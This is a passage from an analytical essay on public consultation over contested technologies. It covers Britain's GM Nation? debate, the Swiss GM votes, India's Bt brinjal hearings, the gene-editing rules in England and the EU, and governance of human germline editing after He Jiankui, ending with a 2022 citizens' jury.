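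If 360 of 1,000 people oppose a technology, and 10 per cent of opponents but only 1 per cent of everyone else send in a form, the organisers will receive 36 forms from opponents and, on average, 6.4 from other people. Opponents will have sent about 85 per cent of the forms, although they make up 36 per cent of the population. In general, if a share *p* of the population is opposed and opponents are *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else, their share of the responses will be *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

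Collecting more forms doesn't solve the problem, because the formula doesn't include the number of replies. Britain had roughly 47 million adults in 2003. If one in 500 opponents and one in 5,000 other adults had replied, the board would have received about 40,000 forms, slightly more than it did, and 85 per cent would still have come from opponents.

The factor of ten is illustrative but plausible. A *New Scientist* article on GMWatch reports that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. If the survey was right about the population, opponents were about nine times as likely as other people to attend.

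The board had looked for signs of an organised campaign by reading 200 of the written answers, and found only three people who had copied out the same list of questions. But opponents could dominate the response without a campaign, because they cared more. The forms can't show how large this effect was, since the result would have been the same if 85 per cent of the population were opposed and people were equally likely to reply whatever their views. Distinguishing between these possibilities required a survey of people who hadn't volunteered.

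Many people ignored the difference. The journalist McCarthy wrote of a deep hostility "across the population". Greenpeace's *The politics of GM in the UK* states that 86 per cent of people firmly opposed growing GM crops, but that was the share of the debate's questionnaire respondents who weren't happy to eat GM food. In the Commons, the Conservative spokesman John Whittingdale said that 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial growing, though the debate had produced no such figure for the public as a whole.

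### The people who were paid no attention until they learned more

Most of the 77 recruits were unsure about GM at first. They met once, spent two weeks researching any aspect of it they chose, and met again. By then they were more willing to believe in some benefits, especially for medicine and developing countries, but more doubtful about others. They were also more worried about every one of the main risks, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. They wanted a delay, with more tests and firmer regulation, whereas just over half of the volunteers wanted no GM crops at all.

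This is evidence against the deficit model, since people learned more and their attitudes mostly hardened. A defender of the model could fairly object that people were still not well informed, because they had learned the wrong things. According to the board, most of them relied on second-hand reports of research, often from interested parties, and didn't check their accuracy. But then the effect of informing people depends on which sources they trust, and in 2003 many of them didn't trust the government or the companies.

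The evidence is also thin. Only 77 people took part, and the board had no comparison group that met twice without studying the subject, so some of the change in opinion may have come from participants talking to each other. In a letter to *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged the board's use of the groups to show that the volunteers were representative. The organisers replied that the groups' real value was in tracking how opinions changed.

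The board went further in its report, giving as a key message that people's attitudes harden as they engage more. Its evidence for the volunteers was that the most hostile people had been to the most meetings, but this could just as well mean that hostile people go to more meetings. Among people who had attended a GM meeting for the first time, 32 per cent said they had changed their minds at least a little, but the board doesn't report in which direction.

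### Verdicts on the debate

Industry groups dismissed the exercise at once. Vivian Moses of CropGen, a lobby group with biotechnology funding, complained that at best about 1 per cent of a town had turned up to the meetings he and his colleagues attended, and that openly anti-GM organisations had chaired many of them. Just Food reported that anti-GM campaigners had written to Beckett before the debate opened, objecting that people would not have enough time to take part.

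The evaluators, who had watched the debate from behind the scenes, were more balanced in their judgment. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) describes the debate as innovative but flawed in both design and execution. It blames the lack of time and money, political pressure, and the organisers' limited knowledge of how to design such a process. Its most serious criticism, which the Open University course quotes, is that the debate failed to engage "the broad mass of hitherto disengaged members of the lay public". Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, told FoodNavigator (*British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*) that the survey broadly supported the board's conclusions about public concern and independent regulation, but that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings implied.

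MPs on the Commons environment committee called the debate "an opportunity missed" and said it was underfunded, according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003). Michael Meacher, environment minister until June 2003, thought the government had kept the debate cheap because it didn't want too many people to join in.

Grant defended the debate on the grounds that, unlike in a normal consultation, people sat around a table and had to answer each other and give reasons for what they believed. He had also told everyone that it was not a referendum, and had got Beckett to promise a public response to the findings. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the official aim, which was to inform the government about the "nature and spectrum" of public views. Volunteers can reveal a spectrum quite well. They raised cross-contamination, corporate control of food and whether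 poor countries needed GM crops at all, and a pollster might not have thought to ask about some of these. The debate was unreliable only as a measure of how many people held each view.

The public seems to have liked the idea of such debates. In the evaluators' survey, 34 per cent thought they would be very useful for other new technologies and 43 per cent thought they would be fairly useful. Forty-five per cent wanted a personal say in GM policy, compared with 27 per cent in a smaller survey the year before.

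### The decision of March 2004

On 9 March 2004 Beckett told the Commons what the government had decided. Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape from the trials, anywhere in the EU, under the weedkiller regimes that the researchers had tested. It would agree in principle to Chardon LL, a GM maize for feeding cattle that belonged to the German company Bayer. Beckett attached two main conditions:

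- Farmers would have to grow the maize as they had in the trials, or in some other way that did no harm to the environment.
- Bayer would have to monitor changes in the weedkillers used on conventional maize, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its EU consent, which expired in October 2006.

This followed the trial results closely. The GM beet and spring oilseed rape had been worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, and the maize had been better. But the maize result had an obvious weakness, because farmers had sprayed most of the conventional maize with atrazine. This weedkiller was so harsh that almost any alternative would look good by comparison, and the EU was about to phase it out. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004) argues that this made the comparison invalid. European Sources Online's *MPs’ call for further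 trials ignored* (2004) records that on 5 March the Commons Environmental Audit Committee had asked the government to delay approval and run new trials. Beckett replied that a separate group of scientists had studied the problem and found that the result still held.

Several MPs asked why the government had consulted the public at all. Whittingdale quoted leaked minutes showing that a cabinet committee had expected the public to be unreceptive to the decision. Beckett answered that the debate had never been a referendum. She said it had shown that people wanted caution and strong regulation, and that they were getting both. She also cited the independent evaluation as a sign that public concern was perhaps less deep and widespread than the board had suggested. Gummer, by then a backbencher, called her decision sensible.

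Beckett only partly met IAP2's standard for reporting back after a consultation. She gave MPs a fair enough account of what people had said and argued that her policy was consistent with it, but she didn't identify any change the government had made to the policy because of the debate.

Farmers never planted the maize commercially. On 31 March Bayer announced that it would not go ahead, calling the crop "economically non viable" and blaming the government's constraints (Times Higher Education, 2004). No other company had permission to grow GM maize in Britain, and the government expected no GM crops there for the "foreseeable future", according to the same article, *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*.

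### Why the fields stayed empty

The trials explain the government's decision better than the debate does. The volunteers in the debate were hostile to GM crops in general, but the government approved one crop and rejected others, in line with the wildlife counts from the trials. It would probably have made the same decision if GM Nation? had never happened. The EU procedure also left little room for public opinion, because it depended on an assessment of harm to health and the environment, and even unanimous opposition to the maize would not have been evidence of harm.

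But the maize had passed its trials, so they don't explain why nobody grew it. Beckett expected no planting before spring 2005, and the EU consent ran out in October 2006, so Bayer could count on two growing seasons at most before it had to apply again with new evidence. It would also have needed approval under separate seed and pesticide laws. Bayer blamed the rules when it abandoned the maize, as a company might be expected to, but the dates support its account.

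Shoppers probably mattered too, though less directly than campaigners claimed. Beckett admitted that there was little or no demand for GM produce. But Chardon LL was cattle feed, and British farmers were already feeding their animals imported GM soya without losing customers. Public hostility more clearly affected the cost and timing of planting. Beckett wanted rules for keeping GM and other crops apart before any commercial GM planting, and said that the GM industry would have to pay for any scheme to compensate other farmers. Contamination was one of the volunteers' main worries, so the debate may have strengthened the case for these rules. But the advisory commission had also worked on them, and polls had shown majorities against GM food since the 1990s. It's hard to find any effect of the debate that this older opposition wouldn't have had anyway.

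By 2003 it was also too late to consult people about what bothered them most. On the forms, 85 per cent agreed that GM crops would mainly benefit producers, and 93 per cent that the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest. Companies had decided years before to develop crops that tolerate weedkillers, and the government could only permit or refuse them. A debate at that stage could have delayed planting or changed its conditions, but it couldn't have produced a different kind of crop. Beckett drew a similar lesson for the industry, telling MPs that people had seen little benefit for humans in many of the products and that researchers should look for something with a clear one.

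Some British scientists and policy thinkers therefore began to recommend "upstream" engagement, meaning public discussion held before companies have developed important applications. The next candidate was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. But people knew very little about it, as Collingridge would have predicted. In a January 2004 survey for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which Pidgeon cites, only 19 per cent of respondents had heard of nanotechnology and could offer any definition. The organisers of a debate that early would first have to explain the technology to most participants, whose answers would depend heavily on who explained it.

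## Votes, hearings and later reversals on genetically modified crops, 1998–2026

Opponents of public consultation on new technologies often say that the public will always refuse them, while supporters often say that consultation will settle the dispute. GM Nation? is a poor test of either claim because its volunteers were more hostile to GM crops than the British population. Switzerland held binding votes instead, India held public hearings, and England asked for written comments on a newer kind of altered plant.

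### Two Swiss votes

In Switzerland, campaigners who collect 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on changing the constitution. If most voters and most cantons accept the change, it binds the government.

On 7 June 1998 the Swiss voted on a "gene protection" initiative from 23 environmental, animal-welfare, farming and development groups. As Hardmeier and Scheiwiller (1998), in *Analyse des votations fédérales du 7 juin 1998*, explain, it proposed three bans:

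- making, acquiring or trading in genetically modified animals
- releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment
- patenting such animals and plants, or the processes used to make them

Times Higher Education's *Swiss take genes to the polls* (1998) reported that polls were roughly even just before the vote and that scientists had protested in the streets of Zurich. The initiative then lost by two to one.

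The prospect of new medical treatments seems to have decided the vote. In the post-vote survey that Hardmeier and Scheiwiller analysed, 77 per cent of voters agreed that genetic engineering makes new treatments possible for AIDS, cancer and other diseases. But 58 per cent agreed that the risks of releasing altered organisms were impossible to define or control, and more than two in five of these people had still voted no. In *A vote for alien seeds*, an official of the environmental group WWF told Down To Earth that many people had voted no to support medicine while sharing her worry about the environment. The survey largely supports her claim, though she was on the losing side and had a reason to make it.

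In November 2005 the Swiss voted on a narrower proposal, to keep their farming free of genetically modified plants and animals for five years. The government and parliament again advised voters to reject it, but this time the voters approved it. *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten* (Menzi, 2010) reports that the lower house had tied on its recommendation, and its president cast the deciding vote. The totals in the table are the Swiss government's official counts (Conseil fédéral, 1998; Bundesrat, 2006).

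| | June 1998 | November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Permanent bans on GM animals, releases and patents | Five-year ban on GM plants and animals in Swiss farming |
| Yes | 624,964 (33.3%) | 1,125,835 (55.7%) |
| No | 1,252,302 (66.7%) | 896,482 (44.3%) |
| Cantons in favour | None | All |
| Yes vote in Zurich | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| Yes vote in Vaud | 16.8% | 62.6% |

Swiss voters protected medical research in 1998 and restricted farming in 2005. The 2005 proposal did not affect medicine, but this only partly explains the different results, because most voters misunderstood its scope. According to Hirter and Linder (2005), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, 68 per cent of those who voted described the proposal as a general ban on genetic engineering, and only about a third knew that it covered just Swiss farming. Most of those who voted no were worried about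 research, as in 1998.

Voters understood the time limit better. About two-thirds of those who described a general ban also said it would last five years. Of all voters, 73 per cent thought a pause made sense because many questions were still open, and even among those who voted no, 55 per cent agreed.

The two campaigns also differed. In 1998 the opponents of the bans spent heavily and recast "gene protection" as a ban on genetic engineering. The 2005 campaign was rather lukewarm. Business had much less to lose than in 1998, and the Swiss farmers' union supported the moratorium. The business federation economiesuisse regretted the result, but its *Auftrag für mehr Forschung und liberale Öffnungszeiten* (2005) called the moratorium irrelevant in practice, since strict licensing rules made commercial growing hardly possible anyway.

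The French-speaking cantons shifted the most between the two votes. They had opposed the 1998 bans most strongly, but most of them approved the 2005 moratorium by large majorities. Vaud swung by 46 points, which a fixed national or regional fear of genetic engineering can't explain.

Even a binding vote doesn't ensure that people know what they are voting on. In the survey, 13 per cent of those who voted no in 2005 said they had meant to reject genetic engineering, which required a yes vote. If that share is right, the true majority was nearer 61 per cent.

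The moratorium was meant to allow time for research, and a Swiss national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic engineering. Parliament kept the moratorium anyway and has now extended it four times, most recently to 2030, as Buhl explains in *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*. The government now wants a law that would allow some gene-edited plants under conditions. The two big supermarket chains, Coop and Migros, belong to an association that supports such plants.

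Opponents are trying to get a third vote. In February 2026 they submitted an initiative for risk assessment and compulsory labels, with what they said were more than 133,000 signatures (Marjanović, 2026, *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*). Officials thought only about 96,400 were valid, too few to force a vote. The organisers disputed this, and the government ordered a recount, according to SRF's *Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative*.

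### India's hearings on Bt brinjal

A caterpillar called the fruit and shoot borer ruins much of India's brinjal (aubergine) crop, so farmers spray their plants many times a season. The Indian seed company Mahyco, part-owned by Monsanto, gave brinjal a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) so that the plant makes a protein that kills the caterpillar. In October 2009 India's regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, cleared Bt brinjal for commercial release. It would have been the country's first GM food crop, although Indian farmers already grew Bt cotton.

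The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, did not let the approval take effect. He published the expert report it was based on, invited comments, and chaired seven public hearings in January and February 2010, in cities from Kolkata to Bangalore. About 8,000 people came, including scientists, seed company staff, doctors, consumer groups, campaigners, and farmers on both sides. Like the volunteers in Britain, they had chosen to take part, so their views were poor evidence of what Indians in general thought.

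On 9 February Ramesh imposed a moratorium, which he justified without counting speakers. In his decision note, he pointed out that scientists disagreed about whether the safety tests were adequate, and that much of the testing had not been independent of the company. State governments, which have the main responsibility for farming, had written to him with doubts. The gene might also spread to India's many native varieties of brinjal, and he saw no food shortage that made the decision urgent.

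These reasons would have been just as good if nobody had come to the hearings, which is a point in their favour. The regulator had decided that the crop passed the required tests, but Ramesh doubted that those tests were sufficient, a judgment a minister may fairly make. He also explained his decision at length, and more openly than Beckett did in Britain, by saying what he had heard and how it affected his thinking. His condition for lifting the moratorium was weak because it required independent studies to establish the crop's safety to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals, but he didn't say how to tell when the public was satisfied.

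The moratorium that resulted from the hearings was still in force more than a decade later. Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal in 2013, and in 2019 Indian officials found a farmer in the state of Haryana growing it illegally. India's regulator cleared a GM mustard in 2022. Opponents challenged the approval in the Supreme Court, where two judges disagreed in 2024.

### England's consultation on gene editing

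Older genetic engineering usually adds a gene from another species. Gene editing changes an organism's DNA at a chosen place, and the finished plant may contain no foreign DNA. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants were still subject to the GM rules. After Britain left the EU, England could set different rules.

In January 2021, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) opened a ten-week written consultation on whether gene-edited organisms should remain under the GM rules if traditional breeding could have produced them. The government already said in the consultation paper that it thought they should not.

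Defra received 6,440 replies. According to its summary, 88 per cent of individuals and 64 per cent of businesses wanted to keep the GM rules, while 63 per cent of academic institutions and 82 per cent of public bodies did not want to keep them. Campaign groups put the overall share against the change at 85 per cent. The government went ahead anyway, and the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act became law in March 2023. The Act exempts "precision-bred" plants and animals from the GM rules if their genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. The detailed rules for plants came into force in November 2025. They provide for a public register but do not require food labels.

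### The new EU rules

The EU then moved in the same direction. In the European Commission's 2022 public consultation, about four in five participants thought the existing GM rules were unsuitable for plants produced by the new techniques. A large majority of respondents to England's consultation a year earlier had taken the opposite view. The questionnaires differed, but the gap more likely came from who replied than from such a large difference in public opinion between England and the EU.

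On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation on "new genomic techniques", or NGTs, which include gene editing. It divides the plants into two classes, as The Brussels Times explains in *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*:

- NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Seed bags must carry a label, and a public database will list the varieties.
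- NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and any member state may ban farmers from growing them.

Parliament insisted that plants engineered to survive weedkillers or produce insecticides, the traits people had fought over in Britain and India, could never count as NGT-1. Organic farmers may not use either class of NGT plant. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) counts these exclusions and the organic ban among the reform's remaining limitations, but they are also signs that objections changed the law.

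The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but won't apply until 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants remain under the GM rules until then, according to the European Commission. It has already put pressure on neighbouring Switzerland, where both sides called for action after the vote, as Schuller (2026) reports in *Gentech*. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) places the regulation within the scope of the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU rules in force in Northern Ireland.

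### When a government may overrule the replies

A consultation leaves the decision with the government, which has good reason not to follow the majority of replies when respondents chose to take part. If Defra and the European Commission had each had to follow the majority of the replies they received, a few thousand volunteers on each side would have given neighbouring countries opposite laws. So the English government did nothing wrong merely by deciding against most of the replies.

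But the government still owed respondents an answer to their reasons. Many thought that gene-edited organisms were riskier than traditionally bred ones. This is a factual claim, and the government could answer it with evidence, as it did by citing its scientific advisers. Others wanted to know what they were eating. Proof that a food is safe doesn't address that concern, because people may want to avoid the food for other reasons.

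The objectors' demand for labels had wider public support. The Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety in England, commissioned workshops and a survey from Ipsos MORI in 2021. Most participants knew very little about gene editing. They tended to think it safer and more natural than older genetic modification and were willing to regulate it separately, but most wanted labels on food containing gene-edited ingredients. These findings supported the government's decision to relax the GM rules much more strongly than its decision not to require labels. The EU also chose not to require labels on NGT-1 food. Only the seed needs one, so shoppers who want to avoid such food will have to buy organic.

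The English consultation also came late in the government's thinking. Boris Johnson had promised in his first speech as prime minister, in July 2019, to free British bioscience from the rules against genetic modification. A government that has already settled a policy may still consult on how to carry it out, but it should ask about details such as labels and registers instead of inviting people to vote on the principle.

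Overruling a binding vote is different, because the government has given the decision to voters. If it dislikes the result, it can ask them again when circumstances have changed. The Swiss moratorium made this easier because, unlike India's, it had an end date, and parliament has had to decide each time whether to renew it.

### What the refusals cost and saved

The case for refusing GM crops on health grounds has become weak. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. But they also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major farming problem, and that GM crops had not visibly sped up the growth of American yields.

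The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found larger benefits. On average, GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and had cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were greater in poor countries, and greater for insect-resistant crops than for those that tolerate weedkillers. A country can't work out from these averages what it would gain from a particular crop. Many of the studies also compared farmers who had chosen GM seed with farmers who hadn't, and those who adopt a new seed early may already be better at farming.

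The evidence for Bt brinjal is stronger and comes from Bangladesh. Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Farmers in half the villages grew Bt brinjal, and the rest grew the same variety without the gene. Yields were about 51 per cent higher in the Bt villages, and farmers there spent less on pesticides. The trial covered only one season, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Indian farmers face the same pest, however, and it is reasonable to think that many of them have lost money and handled more pesticide because of the moratorium. In 2008, before the hearings, Vijesh Krishna and Qaim estimated that Bt brinjal hybrids could be worth about $108 million a year to India. They relied on the developer's field trials, so the figure may be too high.

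In March 2010, a month after Ramesh's decision, Monsanto reported that a cotton pest in Gujarat had become resistant to its first Bt cotton, which produces the same protein as Bt brinjal. Brinjal borers could also become resistant if farmers planted Bt brinjal everywhere without leaving ordinary plants nearby, where susceptible insects survive and breed with resistant ones. This risk was a reason for caution, and a delay spent planning for it would have been useful. But resistance mainly threatens the crop's benefits, and a moratorium prevents those benefits from the start.

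Switzerland probably lost much less. According to the research programme that reported in 2012, the GM crops then available were likely to bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit, and the farmers' union hoped that a GM-free reputation would help them compete. The EU's loss may have been larger. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated in 2022 that growing GM varieties of major crops could have avoided greenhouse gas emissions equal to about 7.5 per cent of the EU's farm emissions. Most of that reduction comes from a model in which higher European yields prevent land from being cleared elsewhere, so it is far less certain than the brinjal harvests in Bangladesh.

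## Human genome editing and the promise of societal consensus, 2015–2026

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept human genetic engineering, which nobody could yet do, off the agenda. By 2015 biologists had CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap tool that could cut DNA at a chosen place in human cells. Somatic editing changes cells such as blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable editing changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the child can pass the change on. Couples with a genetic disease in the family could use it to have a healthy child, although many can already do so by testing several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and implanting an unaffected one. An edit may miss its target or reach only some of the embryo's cells, and if it spread through later generations, it would be hard to remove.

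### The consensus condition of 2015

In January 2015 a group of biologists and ethicists, including Baltimore and Berg, met in Napa, California. They had heard rumours, soon confirmed, that researchers in China were trying CRISPR on human embryos. Hurlbut (2015) recounts in *Limits of Responsibility* that they described themselves as "interested stakeholders" and then called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. That December the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held a three-day summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired its twelve-member organising committee, which included Berg. Ten members were scientists or doctors, and the other two were the philosopher Françoise Baylis and a professor of law and bioethics.

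The National Academies committee's statement *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) set two conditions for using heritable editing in patients. Researchers had to resolve the questions of safety and effectiveness, and there had to be "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The second condition went well beyond Asilomar, where scientists had set only conditions that scientists could meet.

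The committee didn't say who would decide whether a consensus existed, how they would decide, or which society had to reach it. It wrote that each nation has the authority to regulate what happens within its borders, but also that all nations share the human genome, so it was unclear whether a British consensus would have been enough for Britain. The committee did ask the academies to create a continuing international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public. The academies' presidents welcomed the call for them to lead a global discussion, according to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015).

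In February 2017 a committee of 22 experts, convened by the US academies, concluded that heritable editing could eventually be justified for certain medical conditions, as *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports. The committee recommended public participation before any trials but dropped the earlier requirement for consensus.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by altering CCR5, the gene for a protein the virus uses to enter cells. A third child was born later to another couple. In both couples only the father had HIV, and Chinese rules barred them from other kinds of assisted reproduction, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo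 Editing* (2022).

The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the work irresponsible, citing a weak medical reason, a badly designed study, failures to protect the people involved, and secrecy. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019.

Many critics accused He of breaking an international consensus. Baylis replied in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* that it wasn't clear what the scientific consensus on heritable changes was. Britain already allowed one such change, replacing the faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) in an egg or embryo. She had a point about the wider principle, but He's case was clear. The 2015 committee had said that no proposed use met either of its conditions, and nothing since then had made it acceptable to edit a healthy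 embryo to resist HIV.

Defenders of self-restraint can say that one man, He Jiankui, broke a rule that nearly everyone else kept. Scientists condemned him within days, and when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed in 2019 to edit embryos against inherited deafness, he didn't get permission. No other births from edited embryos have been confirmed. Critics can reply that several American scientists later acknowledged that He Jiankui had told them about his plans or the pregnancy. Some had urged him to stop, but none of them made it public, and the 2015 statement gave them nobody to report him to.

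So the norm mostly held, but there was no working system behind it. Few laboratories could join DNA in 1974, but thousands now use CRISPR, so colleagues can't easily watch one another. It took a criminal court to punish He Jiankui, and China tightened its rules after the scandal. A public consultation wouldn't have stopped him either, because he worked in secret. The norm isn't secure. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, though it said it was in no hurry to use the technique.

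The Hong Kong organisers, by contrast, thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, though they still opposed any for the time being. Their criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need, the absence of reasonable alternatives and attention to effects on society. They left out societal consensus, and expected public acceptance, and therefore policy, to vary between jurisdictions. Five of the 14 organisers had been on the 2015 committee that set the consensus condition.

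In March 2019 Baylis, Berg, the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and others tried to restore it by proposing in *Nature* that countries voluntarily ban clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country would then allow particular uses only after establishing broad societal consensus within its borders.

### An observatory instead of a summit

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha had doubted the summit before it met. Their essay criticising Asilomar, in Issues in Science and Technology, also proposed an alternative. They wanted the public to help choose the questions, including who could afford the treatments, and to return to them as people gained experience. They also wanted societies to be free to refuse a technology altogether. One of their examples was the German Ethics Council, which split 13 to 11 in 2011 over testing embryos for disease. The minority wanted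 a complete ban, and parliament allowed testing only under strict conditions.

They were nearly as critical of citizens' juries and similar exercises, which they considered one-off events whose agendas experts had fixed. They wrote that these events fail to reach poor and marginal people in any meaningful way.

After the He affair, the academies set up an international commission to work out how heritable editing might proceed. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) called this premature and objected that a single body would set the agenda for countries that regulate very differently. They wanted scientists to examine their own practices together with scholars from other fields and public representatives from varied social, political and religious backgrounds. The commission's 2020 report did deal mainly with science and technique, a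 limit it acknowledged. In *Heritable human genome editing*, the bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully (2020) thought this acknowledgement was at least a step in the right direction.

Jasanoff and Hurlbut had already proposed a permanent alternative in 2018, a Global Observatory for Genome Editing that would collect ethical and policy views from around the world, follow the debate and hold regular meetings. After the Observatory's 2025 summit, the organisers published a statement in *A Reset for Bioethics* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and colleagues, 2025). They called for a "new social compact" in which deliberation no longer starts from the science, covers more questions, and reconsiders both the limits of research and who gets its benefits and risks. Baylis and Matthew Porteus, a gene-therapy researcher who had helped to organise the Hong Kong summit, both signed it.

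An observatory of this kind could notice objections that a committee of biologists would miss, but it is less clear how its work would lead to a decision. In their 2015 essay, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha wanted conversations to continue "for as long as it takes" to build new norms. That is reasonable advice for a society, but a regulator would find it hard to follow when an application arrives. Someone would also have to choose who took part, and an observatory run by academics has no more mandate from voters than an academy has.

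### When consensus becomes a veto

Baylis has given the fullest account of what consensus would mean. It doesn't require unanimity, but those who disagree must recognise that others have properly heard them, and must feel able to stop opposing the majority without being morally compromised.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Editing the Human Genome* (2020) argues that requiring societal consensus would in practice create a "naysayer's veto". Someone who believes that editing embryos is eugenics probably can't give up that objection in good conscience, even if everyone listens politely. If enough people feel that way, the majority can never go ahead. It considers a supermajority as a milder test, but asks why heritable editing should need one when embryonic stem cell research and artificial intelligence do not.

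The rule is also lopsided, because it requires consensus to permit editing but not to prohibit it. A critic in Medical Xpress (2019) asked whether a moratorium shouldn't itself need broad societal consensus, given its effects on scientists and others. The best defence is that a country can lift a ban but can't easily remove a genetic change from a family line. That justifies caution, and perhaps requiring a large majority, but not a condition that nobody can ever show has been met.

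Britain's decision on mitochondrial donation suggests a more practical test than consensus, which is whether opponents know who is deciding and when, and can campaign to reverse the decision. The fertility regulator consulted the public in 2012, and in February 2015 the House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to legalise the treatment. A quarter of the MPs who voted were against it, so this was hardly a consensus in Baylis's sense, but it met this test. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births from the treatment.

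In the United States, Congress has used a clause in its annual budgets to stop the drug regulator from considering trials of heritable editing. Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* calls this an important stopgap but argues that it doesn't rest on real deliberation and that legislators should hold the debate themselves. That would give the decision to people whom voters can remove, unlike the members of the academies or the Observatory.

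### A jury of patients

In September 2022 Wellcome Connecting Science, which works on public engagement with genetics, held a four-day citizens' jury on a campus near Cambridge, England. It asked the jurors whether there were "any circumstances" in which a British government should consider changing the law to allow human embryo editing for serious genetic conditions.

The jurors were people with genetic conditions and their close relatives, not a sample of the British public. The organisers advertised through a network of patient groups because they wanted to know whether patients would push for a change in the law. From 95 eligible applicants they chose 24, partly at random and partly to balance sex, age, ethnicity and type of disease. Three then fell ill, all of them Black British people with inherited blood disorders. Of the 21 who remained, seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents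 of someone with one, and five were other close relatives. Each received £800 and expenses.

On the first two days the jurors questioned geneticists, counsellors and a former government adviser. They heard bioethicists for and against editing, including Scully, who argued for waiting. They also heard Christian and Islamic views, and a disabled speaker who saw editing as a threat to disabled people's identity. The organisers told the jurors to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate. This left them free to concentrate on the ethics, whereas Asilomar had set ethics aside to concentrate on safety.

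At the end of the second day, 16 jurors answered yes, two answered no, and three said they didn't know. Some then complained that the word "any" made the question leading, because it was so hard to answer no. They were right, since even someone with grave doubts can usually imagine some circumstance in which a government should consider something. The facilitators kept the question but replaced the answers with a scale from 0 to 10.

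| Position on the scale | Third day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10: the government should be debating a change now, or close to that view | 5 | 13 |
| 8: it should consider a change, but only with strong guarantees | 9 | 4 |
| 6–7: leaning towards yes, with conditions | 5 | 2 |
| 2–3: against a change for now | 2 | 2 |

The official result was 17 to 4, though the four included two people who leaned towards yes. Wellcome announced in its headline that the jury had voted "in favour of editing human embryos", and GMWatch fairly objected that the jurors had only voted for the government to consider a change. The jurors had also attached 15 recommendations, including limiting editing to cases with no alternative, defining which conditions were serious enough, offering editing through public health services, and protecting edited people from discrimination by insurers.

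The jurors' support grew firmer while they were drafting these safeguards, after they had heard nearly all the evidence. The safeguards may have reassured them, but four days with parents who had lost children could have had the same effect, and there was no comparison group to tell which. The jurors also disagreed in a way that a survey of "patients" would have hidden. Parents often wanted to prevent the suffering they had seen, while some people living with a condition took this as a judgment on the worth of their own lives.

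*UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023) found that most jurors felt able to contribute, but that concerns about unequal health care raised by jurors from ethnic minorities got little attention in the table discussions. The organisers had an interest in the subject, because Wellcome Connecting Science belongs to the same legal entity as the Sanger Institute, a large genome laboratory.

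Nobody with the power to change the law had asked for the jury, and it's hard to find any effect on policy. Its organisers published their report and planned a briefing for policymakers, but British law still forbids doctors to implant an edited embryo. The jury's result isn't enough to establish even the kind of consensus Baylis describes, because two of the 21 jurors remained opposed for now and nobody recorded whether they could have accepted the majority's view with a clear conscience.

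### Asilomar again, and mirror life

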